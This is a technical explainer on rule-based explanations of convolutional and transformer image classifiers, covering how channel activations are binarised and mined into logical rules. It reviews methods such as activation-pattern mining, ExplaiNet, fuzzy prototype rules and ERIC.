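# Rule-based explanations of feature interactions in convolutional networks

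## Channels, feature vectors and logical rules

A convolutional network is a neural network that passes an image through a stack of layers and outputs a score for each class, such as "bedroom" or "kitchen". Each layer detects patterns in the previous layer's output. A single layer usually has hundreds of learned detectors, and the network's answer depends on many of them together. Rule-based explanations express this dependence as logical rules, typically of the form "if detectors 12 and 40 are active and detector 7 is not, the answer is bedroom". A set of such rules substitutes for part of the network's computation.

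El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, date the first method for extracting rules from a neural network to 1988. Many papers followed in the 1990s, then interest declined until it returned with deep learning. Most of the older methods suit small networks with binary or categorical inputs. With images, the inputs are only pixels, so researchers write the rules in terms of the network's internal detectors instead.

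The more familiar explanation of an image classifier is a heatmap, which colours the regions that mattered most to the answer. As *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) points out, a heatmap hides which detectors contributed because it adds up the contributions of all detectors at each place. If a heatmap is bright over the handle and spout of a teapot, it doesn't show whether the network needed both parts, either one, or a spout to the right of a handle. In *Telling More with Concepts and Relations*, Finzel, Hilme and colleagues (2024) set out to provide this information with rules.

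### What a convolutional layer outputs

A convolutional layer slides filters, which are small grids of learned weights, across its input. At each position, it multiplies a filter's weights by the input values underneath, adds up the products and, in most networks, replaces a negative total with zero. The result, called the activation, is high where the input resembles the pattern that the filter responds to. Each filter produces a grid of activations called a feature map. A filter and its feature map together form a channel, though many papers call this a "kernel" or "filter". The layer's output is the stacked feature maps of all channels, a block of numbers with a height, a width and a depth equal to the number of channels.

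Take a very small layer with a 2-by-2 grid and three channels, and suppose that a photograph of a bedroom produces these twelve numbers:

| Position | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Top right | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Bottom left | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Bottom right | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

Each column is a feature map written out as a list, and it shows where in the image one pattern occurs. Channel 2, for example, is strong at the top left and the bottom right and close to zero elsewhere. Each row is a spatial feature vector, which lists all channels' values at one position and so shows which patterns occur there. The top left has the vector (0.9, 0.7, 0.0). *ChannelExplorer* (Rahat-uz-Zaman, Wang and Rosen, 2025) calls the feature maps "channel activations" and the spatial feature vectors "spatial activations".

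Real blocks are much larger. In VGG-16, a sixteen-layer network that many of these studies use, the last block of convolutional layers produces 512 feature maps of 7 by 7, according to *Generating Human-Interpretable Rules from Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025). That makes 25,088 numbers for one image, which can be read as 512 maps of 49 values or as 49 vectors of 512 values. Standard versions of ResNet, another common family of networks, reach 2,048 channels (*Soft-CAM*, 2025).

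The choice of cut determines what counts as one example when an algorithm learns rules. Treating each position as an example gives 49 examples per image in VGG-16, while treating the whole image as one example requires first reducing each feature map to a single number. Each position in a late layer corresponds to a sizeable patch of the photograph, and neighbouring patches overlap.

### Turning the numbers into rules

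Logical rules operate on true and false values, so the next step is to binarise the channel values by choosing a threshold and counting a channel as active if its value reaches it. With a threshold of 0.5, the top-left vector (0.9, 0.7, 0.0) becomes (true, true, false). The top right becomes (false, false, true), the bottom left (false, false, false) and the bottom right (false, true, false). Published methods usually fit a separate threshold to each channel, as *NEUROLOGIC* (2025) does. Binarisation discards information whatever the threshold. At 0.5, for example, 0.51 and 5.1 both become true, while 0.49 becomes false despite being close to 0.51.

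A literal is a single condition, either "channel 1 is active", for short c1, or its negation, ¬c1. Literals joined by "and" (∧) form a conjunction. Conjunctions joined by "or" (∨) form a formula in disjunctive normal form, or DNF. Every row of the toy block yields a conjunction that describes it exactly, and the four together yield a DNF that is true at every position of the bedroom photograph:

(c1 ∧ c2 ∧ ¬c3) ∨ (¬c1 ∧ ¬c2 ∧ c3) ∨ (¬c1 ∧ ¬c2 ∧ ¬c3) ∨ (¬c1 ∧ c2 ∧ ¬c3)

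This rule is useless as an explanation of "bedroom" because its third conjunction is true wherever nothing is active, which could be a patch of blank wall in any room. It needs a contrasting example. Suppose a photograph that the network labels "kitchen" gives the patterns (true, false, false), (false, true, false), (false, false, true) and (false, false, false). Three of the four bedroom conjunctions are also true somewhere in the kitchen. Removing those three leaves one rule: if c1 ∧ c2 ∧ ¬c3, then bedroom.

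The rule can be shortened further to c1 ∧ c2, which separates the two photographs just as well because no kitchen position has channels 1 and 2 active together. Using c1 or c2 alone would also match a kitchen position. These eight positions don't determine whether ¬c3 belongs in the rule. An algorithm designed to find short rules will drop it and one that records whole patterns will keep it, but neither result is evidence about what the network does with channel 3.

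How a feature map is converted to true or false also affects what a rule can distinguish. If each map is summarised by whether the channel is active anywhere in the photograph, both rooms become (true, true, true). No rule over those summaries can separate the rooms, because they differ only in whether two channels are active at the same place. A different summary would keep different information. For example, the values in the bedroom's three maps sum to 1.2, 1.6 and 0.7, so a threshold of 1.0 on the sums would make channel 3 inactive.

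Three channels allow eight patterns, while 512 channels allow 2 to the power of 512, a number with 155 digits, and a layer can easily produce a new pattern for almost every image. *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* (2020) points out that a separate rule for each pattern turns the network into a large lookup table. It instead uses M-of-N rules, which require only that at least M of N literals be true. "At least two of c1, c2 and c3" is short for (c1 ∧ c2) ∨ (c1 ∧ c3) ∨ (c2 ∧ c3), and it resembles what an artificial neuron does when it adds up its inputs. *NEUROLOGIC* builds its DNF from complete patterns, though only over the channels it has retained for a class, and notes that the formula may contain conditions with little bearing on the network's behaviour. In *Symbols and Neurons*, a review of 273 studies, Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano (2026) describe a trade-off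 in which compact rule sets miss edge cases and larger ones become unreadable.

Ordered rule lists and decision trees are also common. An ordered rule list applies its rules in turn: if c1 ∧ c2, then bedroom; otherwise, if c3, then kitchen; otherwise no answer. The second rule applies only when the first does not, so its full condition is c3 ∧ ¬(c1 ∧ c2), and anyone who reads it on its own will misread it. A decision tree tests one condition at a time and branches on the result. The path "channel 1 active, channel 2 active, bedroom" is again a conjunction, and all the paths that end in the same class together form a DNF. *ERIC* (Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi, 2020) obtains its rules from trees in this way.

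### Three senses of "interaction"

Papers in this area often promise to show how features interact, and the word covers at least three different facts.

Multiple channels can be active at the same position, as channels 1 and 2 are at the top left of the toy bedroom. A rule over spatial feature vectors expresses this overlap directly.

Channels may also be active at different positions in the same image. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) found that in a middle layer of the image classifier InceptionV1 (GoogLeNet), the evidence for "fireboat" falls into separate groups of activations that look like windows, a crane and water. The windows alone are stronger evidence for "streetcar", and the water helps to tell the two classes apart. The evidence from a single object can also be spread across positions. In photographs of animals, *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal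 Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (2026) compared the ten channels that carried most of the evidence from the head with the ten that carried most from the body, and found a median of three in common. A rule confined to one position would miss much of such a combination.

The remaining sense concerns effects rather than activity. Two channels interact in this sense when their joint effect on the output differs from the sum of their separate effects. Write s(1,2) for the bedroom score with both channels on, s(1) and s(2) for the score with only one of them on, and s(0) for the score with neither. The interaction is then

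s(1,2) − s(1) − s(2) + s(0).

If the scores are 2, 1, 1 and 0, the result is 0 and the channels' effects add up. If the scores are 5, 1, 1 and 0, the result is 3, and the pair has an effect that neither channel has alone. Measuring this requires an ablation, which means switching channels off and seeing how the output changes.

A learned rule directly shows only that channels are active together, at a position or in an image. The learning algorithm receives truth values and class labels, but not the scores the network would have produced with a channel switched off. Suppose the toy network outputs "bedroom" whenever the score exceeds 1.5. Under both sets of scores above, it does so exactly when channels 1 and 2 are both on. The rule c1 ∧ c2 therefore fits both networks perfectly, although the channels' effects add up in only one of them. A rule may even include a channel that has no effect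 on the score. If that channel is active whenever a useful one is, a rule containing both fits the data as well as a rule containing only the useful one.

The additive case occurs in real networks. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* explains that the class scores in InceptionV1 are a linear function of the activations in the last convolutional layer, so the channels' contributions to a score at that layer add up. A conjunction learned there may still describe the network's answers well, because picking the highest score works like a cut-off, but it cannot reflect a non-additive effect on the score itself. Such effects are possible in earlier layers, where the relation is non-linear. The same article shows sand and water as separate features in a middle layer, both supporting "sandbar", and as nearly a single feature in the last layer. A combination that takes two literals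 in one layer may therefore need only one in a later layer.

The looser use of "interaction" is common. *Generating Human-Interpretable Rules from Convolutional Neural Networks* describes its decision tree over VGG-16 features as capturing the interactions between them. The tree shows which features it tests together before predicting "cat" or "dog", but it doesn't compare their joint effect on the network's output with their separate effects.

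### Surrogates and the kinds of rule extraction

Such a rule set is a surrogate, a simpler model built to imitate the network. Stan and colleagues define the procedure that produces one by three conditions: it leaves the network unchanged, its output approximates the network's predictions on a given range of inputs, and that output has an explicit meaning that people can read. The definition does not require the surrogate to reach its answers the same way the network does, so two separate standards are needed. Fidelity is how often the surrogate's answer matches the network's. Faithfulness is whether the explanation identifies what the network actually uses to reach its answer. (Accuracy compares an answer with the true label.) Authors do not always distinguish fidelity from faithfulness. Finzel and colleagues, for example, call their explanations "faithful" to the network in terms of predictive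 outcomes, which is fidelity under these definitions.

Explanations can also be local, accounting for one decision, or global, accounting for the model's behaviour as a whole. LIME, a widely used local method, makes small changes to one input and fits a simple linear surrogate around that decision, as Sawant and Krejčí (2026) describe in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*. In a hypothetical loan model from *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026), income may settle the decision for one applicant regardless of age, but income alone may explain little about the model overall if its decisions depend on combinations of features. Most rule sets over channels are meant to be global, but the rule that a particular image satisfies also serves as a local explanation.

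The usual classification of rule extraction methods comes from *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995). Pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box and derive rules only from its inputs and outputs. Decompositional methods extract rules for individual units, each stating when a unit is active in terms of the units that feed it, and then chain these rules from input to output. Eclectic methods examine the internal units but produce rules that link inputs directly to outputs. El Mekkaoui and colleagues add that decompositional extraction assumes units with discrete values, which is one reason binarisation is so prominent in this literature.

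Rules extracted layer by layer can match a network's behaviour more closely than rules extracted by a pedagogical approach, which uses only the network's inputs and outputs. *Rule Extraction From Binary Neural Networks With Convolutional Rules for Model Validation* found this by approximating each layer with DNF rules and then combining them. The layers of its networks output only two values, so it did not have to choose a threshold for converting activations to true or false.

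Rules over the channels of an ordinary network fit the scheme less neatly. Townsend and colleagues describe their method as mostly decompositional but partly pedagogical, because it breaks up only some of the layers and treats the others as black boxes. Any rule that links the last convolutional layer directly to a class also mixes the two approaches. In VGG-16, such a rule skips the three layers between the last convolutional layer and the output.

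## Learning rules from the feature vector at each position

When a rule learner treats every position of an image as one example, its rules describe interaction in the sense of channels that are active at the same position. The basic procedure has six steps:

1. Choose a layer, run a set of images through the network and store the layer's output for each image.
2. Cut each output into spatial feature vectors.
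3. Binarise every channel.
4. Give every vector the class of the image it came from.
5. Search for conjunctions that are true at many positions in images of the class and at few positions in other images.
6. Count a new image as a match if any of its positions satisfies any of these conjunctions.

The class in step 4 can be the true label or the network's prediction. A surrogate needs the network's prediction. With true labels, the algorithm learns how the features relate to the photographs' true classes, whether or not the network classifies the photographs correctly.

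### What whole-image summaries lose

The toy bedroom and kitchen became indistinguishable once each channel was recorded only as active or inactive for the whole image. Keeping each channel's maximum value can fail in the same way, as with channels A and B in these two images on a 2-by-2 grid:

| Position | Image 1: A | Image 1: B | Image 2: A | Image 2: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
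| Top right | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Bottom left | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Bottom right | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 |

The maximum of A is 0.9 in both images and the maximum of B is 0.8 in both, so no rule over the maxima can distinguish the images. With a threshold of 0.5, the position rule A ∧ B is true at the top left of image 1 and nowhere in image 2.

Other summaries have the same problem. *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)* (2022) reduces each feature map to summary statistics. It offers the mean together with the standard deviation, because the mean alone doesn't distinguish one high activation from many low ones. Both statistics are still the same for the two images above, since channel B has the same four values in each, in different places. Townsend and colleagues also base ERIC's rules on one value per channel for each image.

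In logical notation, with A(p) for "channel A is active at position p" and ∃ for "there is", the two kinds of rule are

position rule: ∃p [A(p) ∧ B(p)]

whole-image rule: ∃p A(p) ∧ ∃q B(q).

Every image that satisfies the position rule also satisfies the whole-image rule, but not the other way round. Negation reverses this, because the position rule A ∧ ¬B needs only one place where A is on and B is off, as at the top left of image 2, while a whole-image rule with the same literals requires B to be off everywhere, which is true of neither image. "Not B" in a position rule therefore means that B is off at that position, not that it is absent from the image.

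Some evidence suggests that single positions carry information about the class that a summary drops. *Coloring Deep CNN Layers with Activation Hue Loss* (2023) classified images by finding the closest matches among stored activations. Matching individual position vectors gave the highest accuracy, particularly for DenseNet, whose final grid gives 49 vectors per image compared with one global descriptor. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of co-location, because the vectors kept their exact values and there were 49 times as many of them. The paper also showed that matching positions in images of the same class tend to lie in a similar direction from the centre, a regularity that a rule accepting any position ignores. Even where co-location separates the classes well, the network's later layers may not be able to use it.

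### Counting positions and counting images

Take 100 images of a class and 100 other images, each with a 7-by-7 grid, and a rule with these results:

| | Class images | Other images |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 100 | 100 |
| Positions | 4,900 | 4,900 |
| Positions where the rule fires | 270 | 30 |
| Images where it fires at least once | 90 | 10 |

The rule fires at 300 positions, of which 270 belong to the class, so its position precision is 90%. Its position coverage is 270 out of 4,900, or 5.5%. Its image coverage is 90%, because it matches 90 of the 100 class images.

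Low position coverage is expected for a small object. An object that fills three cells of the grid can satisfy a rule at about three positions, which matches the average of three firings per image (270 firings in 90 images). A search that required 10% position coverage would discard this rule and might keep one that describes a large area of sky.

Image precision is also 90% here, since 90 of the 100 matched images belong to the class. It equals position precision only because matched images in this example average three firings both inside and outside the class. If the 30 stray firings fell in 30 different images, image precision would drop to 75% while position precision stayed at 90%. If the 270 firings in class images all fell in just six images, which have enough positions to hold them, image coverage would be 6%, with no change in either position figure. Readers therefore can't judge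 the quality of the image rule from a paper that reports only position figures.

Errors also accumulate over a rule set. An image matches the whole formula if any conjunction fires at any position, so five rules that each match ten of the other images could together match between ten and fifty of them. A stricter criterion reduces this risk but can miss small objects. Under a majority vote, for example, an image where the formula fires at only three of 49 positions would not match. *AtomEx* (2026), which uses scorecards to explain vision transformers (networks that process an image as a grid of patches), applies an intermediate criterion in which a group of patches scores only when it covers enough of the image.

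### Background, overlap and large windows

Step 4 labels every vector from a photograph of a bedroom "bedroom", including those from wall, floor and window. This is a multiple-instance problem, meaning that the label belongs to a collection of examples and nobody knows which of them justify it. Wall that looks the same in bedrooms and kitchens does little harm, because rules about it have low precision and the search drops them. Background that occurs mainly with one class is harder to deal with. If most photographs of boats contain water, "water" makes a precise rule for "boat". That rule may reflect an accident of the photographs or something the network relies on, and the position labels can't distinguish the two.

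Checking whether a rule fires on the object is of limited use because photographers tend to put the object in the middle of the image. In one *AtomEx* test on beagles, 95.8% of the highlighted area lay inside the box drawn around the dog, compared with 95.2% for a plain disc of the same area in the centre of the image.

Neighbouring positions are not independent either. In the worked example, the rule fires at 30 of the 4,900 positions in other images (0.6%). If those firings were independent, the rule would match about 26% of these images, since 1 − (1 − 30/4,900)^49 ≈ 0.26. It matches only 10% because the firings cluster in the same images. The 9,800 vectors therefore provide much less evidence than 9,800 separate photographs would. A fair test must also keep all positions from a photograph on the same side of the split between training and test data. Otherwise, the test data will contain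 near-copies of training examples.

The clusters arise partly because positions share pixels. In VGG-16, each 3-by-3 filter widens the window of pixels that affects a value by two steps of the filter's input grid. Each pooling layer, which keeps the largest value in every 2-by-2 block, widens the window by one more step and then doubles the step size. After thirteen convolutional and five pooling layers, the window measures 212 by 212 pixels in a 224-by-224 image, so a central position depends on nearly the whole image. Pixels near the middle of the window usually count for more, but two channels that are active at the same late position may still respond to things in different parts of the image. Earlier layers have smaller windows and respond to simpler patterns.

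The feature vector at one position also omits the surrounding positions. *SAE-Xplainers* (2026) learns rule sets from data on extreme Earth events to predict when a feature will fire on a patch. Its surrogate does not account for neighbouring patches, whose influence can matter more for some types of event than for others.

### Searching among the conjunctions

With 512 channels and their negations as literals, there are 523,264 conjunctions of two literals, about 178 million of three and about 9.2 trillion of five. Searching this many conjunctions takes computing time and risks chance findings. If each three-literal conjunction matched each image at random with probability one half, about 170 of them would still separate ten class images from ten others without error.

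Frequent-itemset mining shortens the list by keeping only conjunctions that occur often enough. It comes from the analysis of shopping baskets, where a transaction is the set of items in one basket. Here a transaction is the set of channels active at one position, and the support of a set of channels is the share of transactions that contain all of them. A set cannot be more frequent than any of its subsets, so if A ∧ B falls below the minimum support, the search can skip every longer conjunction that contains both. The Apriori algorithm uses this rule as it builds sets of increasing size. The Eclat algorithm stores a list of transactions for each channel and intersects the lists to find where channels are active together. For example, if A is active in transactions 3, 8, 20 and 31 and B in 8, 31 and 40, both are active in 8 and 31.

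Rules with negations need a separate item for each channel being off. If most channels are off at most positions, these items are all frequent and fill the results. Even without negations, mining returns many near-duplicates. If channel C is on wherever A and B are both on, then {A, B} and {A, B, C} have the same support, and a search for "closed" itemsets keeps only the longer one, even though C may not affect the network's output. The CFIRE algorithm uses closed itemsets to combine explanations of individual predictions into global rules for tabular data, and *Improving Compactness and Reducing Ambiguity of CFIRE Rule-Based Explanations* (2026) reduces the size and ambiguity of those rules.

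*Differentiably Discovering Sets of Rules* (2026) describes the output of traditional rule mining as highly redundant and mostly spurious. It proposes RuleNaps, a small neural network whose weights become zeros and ones when it processes data, so its neurons can be read directly as rules. During training, the network treats these weights as continuous numbers so that ordinary gradient-based methods work. RuleNaps scales to hundreds of thousands of features, far more than the number of channels in one layer, but its case study uses breast cancer data, not image networks.

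Greedy rule induction builds each rule one literal at a time instead of testing every conjunction. It starts with the literal that best separates the class, then keeps adding the literal that improves the result most until further literals no longer help. It then removes the examples that the finished rule covers and repeats the search on the rest. In the previous section's toy example of bedrooms and kitchens, c2 is the best single literal, with a precision of two thirds, and adding c1 raises the precision to 100%. The search tests ten of the 26 possible conjunctions. For three literals over 512 channels, it tests 3,066 conjunctions instead of 178 million.

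Greedy search makes this saving but can miss the case that motivates position-level learning. In the two images with channels A and B, each channel is active at one position per image. Neither channel nor its negation separates the images alone, so starting a rule with A or B gives no improvement. With hundreds of channels available, the search will probably start with another one and may never test the pair. Itemset mining would find A ∧ B if the pair were frequent enough.

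Selection by description length deals with the number and length of rules together. The best rule set is the one that minimises

bits needed to write down the rules + bits needed to write down the data once the rules are known.

Without a rule, the 200 image labels in the worked example take 200 bits. The rule divides the images into two groups of 100, each with a 90-to-10 split of labels, and an ideal code stores these labels in about 94 bits, a saving of about 106. If the rule has two literals, specifying it among 523,264 candidates takes 19 bits, much less than it saves. A third literal would take about eight more bits and would have to save more than that. The same calculation over the 9,800 position labels gives a saving of 164 bits instead of 106, before subtracting the bits for the rule, because it counts neighbouring firings as separate evidence. *What's in the Box?* by Fischer, Oláh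 and Vreeken uses description length to choose rules between groups of neurons in different layers.

These searches normally start from fixed thresholds. The NeuRules algorithm in *Neural Rule Lists* instead learns the thresholds, the conjunctions and the order of the rules together by gradient descent, with no separate binarisation step. This avoids setting the thresholds arbitrarily, but the learned thresholds are optimised for prediction and need not match any natural boundary in a channel's behaviour.

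Clustering avoids the search. *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework to Explain Neural Network Latent* (2026) groups the position vectors in each layer of VGG-16 into eight clusters, because many channels are highly correlated and explanations in terms of single channels can become too fine-grained. *Post-hoc Self-explanation of CNNs* (Boubekki and Clemmensen, 2026) replaces the final layer of a ResNet34 with a classifier built on k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. Using activations from the last three blocks improves the explanation maps but slightly reduces accuracy. Neither method produces logical rules. A position's cluster shows which typical pattern the position resembles, but not which channels would have to change for it to fall into another cluster.

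### Activation-pattern mining in VGG-16 and ResNet50

*FICNN* (Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas, 2023), a survey of interpretation methods, describes an early use of itemset mining on convolutional networks. The method cropped patches from images and passed each one through the network separately. It recorded the active neurons of a fully connected layer, a late layer in which every neuron receives input from all positions, and used Apriori to find sets of neurons that recurred in patches of one class. Cropping ensures that the activations come from the patch alone, but the network then receives enlarged fragments unlike anything in its training data.

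Meynen, Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas avoided this in *Interpreting Deep Models by Explaining Their Predictions* (2023) by running complete images through the network and reading the last convolutional layer. They applied the method to VGG-16 and ResNet50 networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

The method first narrows down the positions using Grad-CAM, a common heatmap technique that marks the regions relevant to the predicted class. The algorithm scores random windows by the heat they contain, takes the hottest, erases it from the heatmap and repeats. It then blacks out the chosen patches in the photograph one at a time, and stops adding patches when the class score changes by less than 0.1 between steps. This selection excludes much of the background that would otherwise be given the class label, but it makes the rules depend on Grad-CAM having found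 the right regions.

For each remaining patch, the algorithm enlarges the feature maps to the size of the image, adds up each channel's activation inside the patch and records the 5, 10 or 25 channels with the highest totals. These channel numbers and the predicted class form one transaction. The algorithm uses Eclat to find the sets of channels with a support of at least 0.5 within a class. It then recalculates their support over all classes, forms rules that map channel sets to classes and keeps the ten rules with the highest product of support and confidence (also called precision).

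These rules are looser than conjunctions over single vectors, because two channels can enter the same transaction even if they peak at opposite ends of the patch. "Active" means "among the highest totals", so a channel with generally large values is more likely to count as active than one that responds weakly but selectively. The rules contain no negations, and they overlap between classes. In ResNet50, channels 1583 and 1634 together picked out patches from Siberian huskies, Alaskan malamutes, Eskimo dogs and Greater Swiss Mountain dogs. Another pair of channels grouped artichokes and pineapples with sea anemones and bees.

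To test the rules, Meynen and colleagues set the feature maps of a class's selected channels to zero and measured the network's accuracy on that class. The variant with ten channels per transaction had the largest effect:

| Network | Nothing removed | Random channels removed | Mined channels removed | VEBI channels removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 71.6% | 71.4% | 45.7% | 50.5% |
| ResNet50 | 76.1% | 76.1% | 68.6% | 69.7% |

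The mined channels clearly matter more than random ones. However, removing the channels selected by VEBI, an earlier method that uses sparse regression for each class and learns no combinations, did nearly as much damage with about half as many channels (5.4 per class against 10.2). On VGG-16, VEBI's effect per channel removed was larger, at 3.9 percentage points against 2.5. The experiment removed all of a class's channels at once, so it tested the importance of the whole list, not of any particular combination in a rule.

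### Ranked channels in ExplaiNet

ExplaiNet, from Kaplanoglou and Diamantaras's *Learning local discrete features in explainable-by-design convolutional neural networks* (2024), ranks the channels at each position instead of recording which ones are active. It describes each position by the numbers of its strongest channels, strongest first, so the vectors (0.9, 0.7, 0.0) and (9, 7, 0) both become (1, 2, 3). A ranking needs no threshold, but it can't show that no channel is active. Even a patch of blank wall gets a first, second and third channel, perhaps because of tiny differences.

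The method requires a network with an additional layer. Softmax turns the channel values at each position into positive shares that add up to one, and the layer multiplies each value by one plus its share. This boosts the strongest channel most and makes its weights change more during training, so that channels compete to represent a pattern. An existing network without the layer would need retraining or fine-tuning. Kaplanoglou and Diamantaras added the layer to two families of networks, ResNet and DenseNet, and tested them on small images. The layer did not reduce accuracy. On CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, a 20-layer ResNet scored 91.6% without it and 91.9% with it.

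There are still too many different ranked lists to read, so ExplaiNet compresses them with an algorithm that biologists use to find recurring sequences, or motifs, in DNA. Because DNA has four letters, the method rewrites each channel number in base 4, using two digits for numbers from 0 to 15. The algorithm then finds motifs in each layer, up to a chosen limit (96 in the main experiment), and ExplaiNet assigns each position the number of the motif it fits best.

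From there the explanation is probabilistic. A naive Bayes classifier predicts the class c with the highest value of

P(c) × P(m₁ | c) × P(m₂ | c) × …,

where each m is a motif found in the image and P(m | c) is how often it occurs in images that the network assigns to c. Like step 6 of the basic procedure, this uses the presence of a pattern anywhere in the image. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that motifs occur independently within a class, so a combination of two motifs never counts for more than the motifs do separately. Channels combine inside a motif, and motifs do not interact.

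On the handwritten digits of MNIST, the fidelity of this surrogate depended almost entirely on depth. It was 9.8% at the first of eight levels, about the same as guessing among ten digits, and rose to 53.0% at the fifth, 80.9% at the sixth and 99.6% at the eighth. Kaplanoglou and Diamantaras conclude that the presence of a particular early feature is not a causal reason for the network's answer.

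Each first-level position corresponds to a 7-by-7-pixel area, in which the strokes of a 3 and an 8 look much the same. The digits differ in where the strokes lie, but the surrogate records only which motifs occur somewhere in the image. The later convolutional layers do receive the arrangement. Low fidelity at the first level therefore shows only that the presence of motifs is not enough to reproduce the network's answer, and leaves open how much the early features contribute. The high fidelity at the last level also has limits, since it was measured on ten digits and a network with 16 channels per layer, and the probabilities come from counting what occurs together, without any ablation.

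### Fuzzy rules over patch vectors

*From Image Latent Space to Fuzzy Rules* (Vasilakakis and Iakovidis, 2026) presents a method that learns class rules from the vector at each position of a vision transformer. The transformer, ViT-S/16, divides an image into a 14-by-14 grid of patches and produces a vector of 384 numbers for each patch. A transformer has no convolutional channels, and its layers exchange information between all patches, so each vector can reflect any part of the image. The rule learner needs only a set of vectors with class labels.

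Its literals refer to prototypes, which are typical patch vectors. For each class, the method groups the training patches into clusters and takes the cluster centres as prototypes, between 5 and 15 per class. It then calculates how similar a patch vector f is to each prototype p:

similarity = 1 − (distance from f to p) / (sum of the distances from f to all prototypes).

The method rescales the similarities to a range from 0 to 1, then divides those for each prototype into levels such as low, medium and high. The levels are fuzzy, so a similarity can belong partly to "medium" and partly to "high", with a degree of membership in each. This makes the change between levels less abrupt than it would be with a threshold.

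To classify a patch, the method multiplies its similarity to each prototype by its membership in the best-fitting level, averages the products over the prototypes of each class, and chooses the class with the higher average. To produce readable rules, it records which levels apply to each training patch, keeps only the leading conditions for each class, and deletes duplicates. For example, one patch from an image of a polyp is highly similar to abnormal prototype 6 and has low similarity to normal prototype 1, so the rule assigns it to "abnormal" with a margin of 0.47. The readable rule is a conjunction, but the method classifies by comparing two averages, so a strong match with one prototype can make up for a weak match with another.

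An image counts as abnormal if at least half of its 196 patches do. The tests used two sets of images from inside the digestive tract, KID and Kvasir-v2, and a third, Kvasir-SEG, for outlining polyps. Vasilakakis and Iakovidis compared networks pretrained on everyday photographs (ImageNet) and on digestive-tract images (GastroNet). They split the data by image, held back 40% for testing and averaged the results over ten repeats. The classification scores below are AUC, the probability that a random abnormal image ranks above a random normal one. The outlining scores are Dice, which measures the overlap between two areas on a scale from 0 to 1. All scores come from the network's second-to-last block.

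| Test | Pretraining | Fuzzy rules | Linear classifier | Kernel SVM | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KID (AUC) | GastroNet | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| KID (AUC) | ImageNet | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Kvasir-v2 (AUC) | GastroNet | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Kvasir-v2 (AUC) | ImageNet | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| Kvasir-SEG (Dice) | GastroNet | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
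| Kvasir-SEG (Dice) | ImageNet | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

The rules perform almost as well as stronger classifiers, such as a kernel SVM (which can draw curved boundaries between classes), when the network was pretrained on similar images. The gap is larger when it was not. For KID, the method extracted 35 rules, 17 for normal and 18 for abnormal tissue, none with more than six conditions. Using more prototypes improves performance without lengthening the rules. With three levels, the AUC on KID in the last block rose from 0.78 with five prototypes per class to 0.85 with fifteen. However, a condition such as "abnormal: high" can then refer to any of fifteen patterns, and a reader has to look up which one.

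In the two classification tests, every patch of an abnormal image is labelled "abnormal", even if it shows healthy tissue. Vasilakakis and Iakovidis acknowledge that this may bias the abnormal prototypes towards the general context of the image. In real KID polyp images, the rules marked an average of 124 of the 196 patches as abnormal, and with this kind of training the count can't be used to estimate the polyp's size. Kvasir-SEG avoids the problem because doctors' outlines supply a label for each patch, but few image collections have such outlines.

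The same counts can reveal what is wrong with artificial images. For polyps generated by StyleGAN, the average fell to 85 abnormal patches, below the 98 needed to classify an image as abnormal. One prototype that was the closest match for 10% of real polyp patches never appeared in the generated ones, and a single similarity score would not have identified this missing pattern. For artificial ulcers, the count was 141, close to the 132 for real ulcers.

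Readers interpret a prototype by looking at the real patch nearest to it, but names could also be generated automatically. *When AI reveals what it sees* (idw, 2026) describes a model from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics that translates each patch's vector into concepts with short verbal labels. These concepts could serve as literals, but the announcement presents them as explanations in their own right and does not describe any rule learning.

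Vasilakakis and Iakovidis report that their extracted rules exactly reproduce the decisions of the fuzzy classifier they built on top of the transformer. The rules write out that classifier's calculations. The transformer itself was trained on images without class labels and doesn't classify them as "normal" or "abnormal", so it has no such decisions for the rules to reproduce. The rules show that its patch vectors contain enough information to distinguish diseased tissue from healthy tissue. Explaining a trained image classifier with the same method would require replacing the medical labels with that classifier's predictions and measuring the agreement again.

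## Rules over whole-image channel activity: ERIC and NeSyFOLD

Rule learning is simpler when each example is a whole image. The last convolutional layer of VGG-16 then gives one row of 512 truth values per image, one for each channel. The rules can no longer show whether channels are active at the same position, but every example has its own label. Later work on this design builds mainly on ERIC (2020) and NeSyFOLD (2023).

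### From a feature map to one truth value

ERIC adds up the absolute values in a feature map, which gives the map's L1 norm. For channel k and image i, with A(k, i, p) for the activation at position p, the norm is

a(k, i) = Σₚ |A(k, i, p)|.

The threshold is the channel's average norm over the n training images,

θ(k) = (1/n) Σᵢ a(k, i),

and the channel counts as active in image i if a(k, i) > θ(k). The three maps of the toy bedroom have norms of 1.2, 1.6 and 0.7. If channel 3 averages 0.5 over the training set and channel 2 averages 2.0, channel 3 is active in the bedroom and channel 2 is not, although channel 2 has the larger norm.

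"Active" therefore means "more active than usual in this collection of images". For example, a tree detector might have a norm of 6 on street photographs, 4 on highways and 2 on deserts. With equal numbers of each, the mean is 4 and the channel is active on the street photographs. If forest roads with a norm of 13 replace the highways, the mean rises to 7 and the same street photographs now satisfy the condition "no trees".

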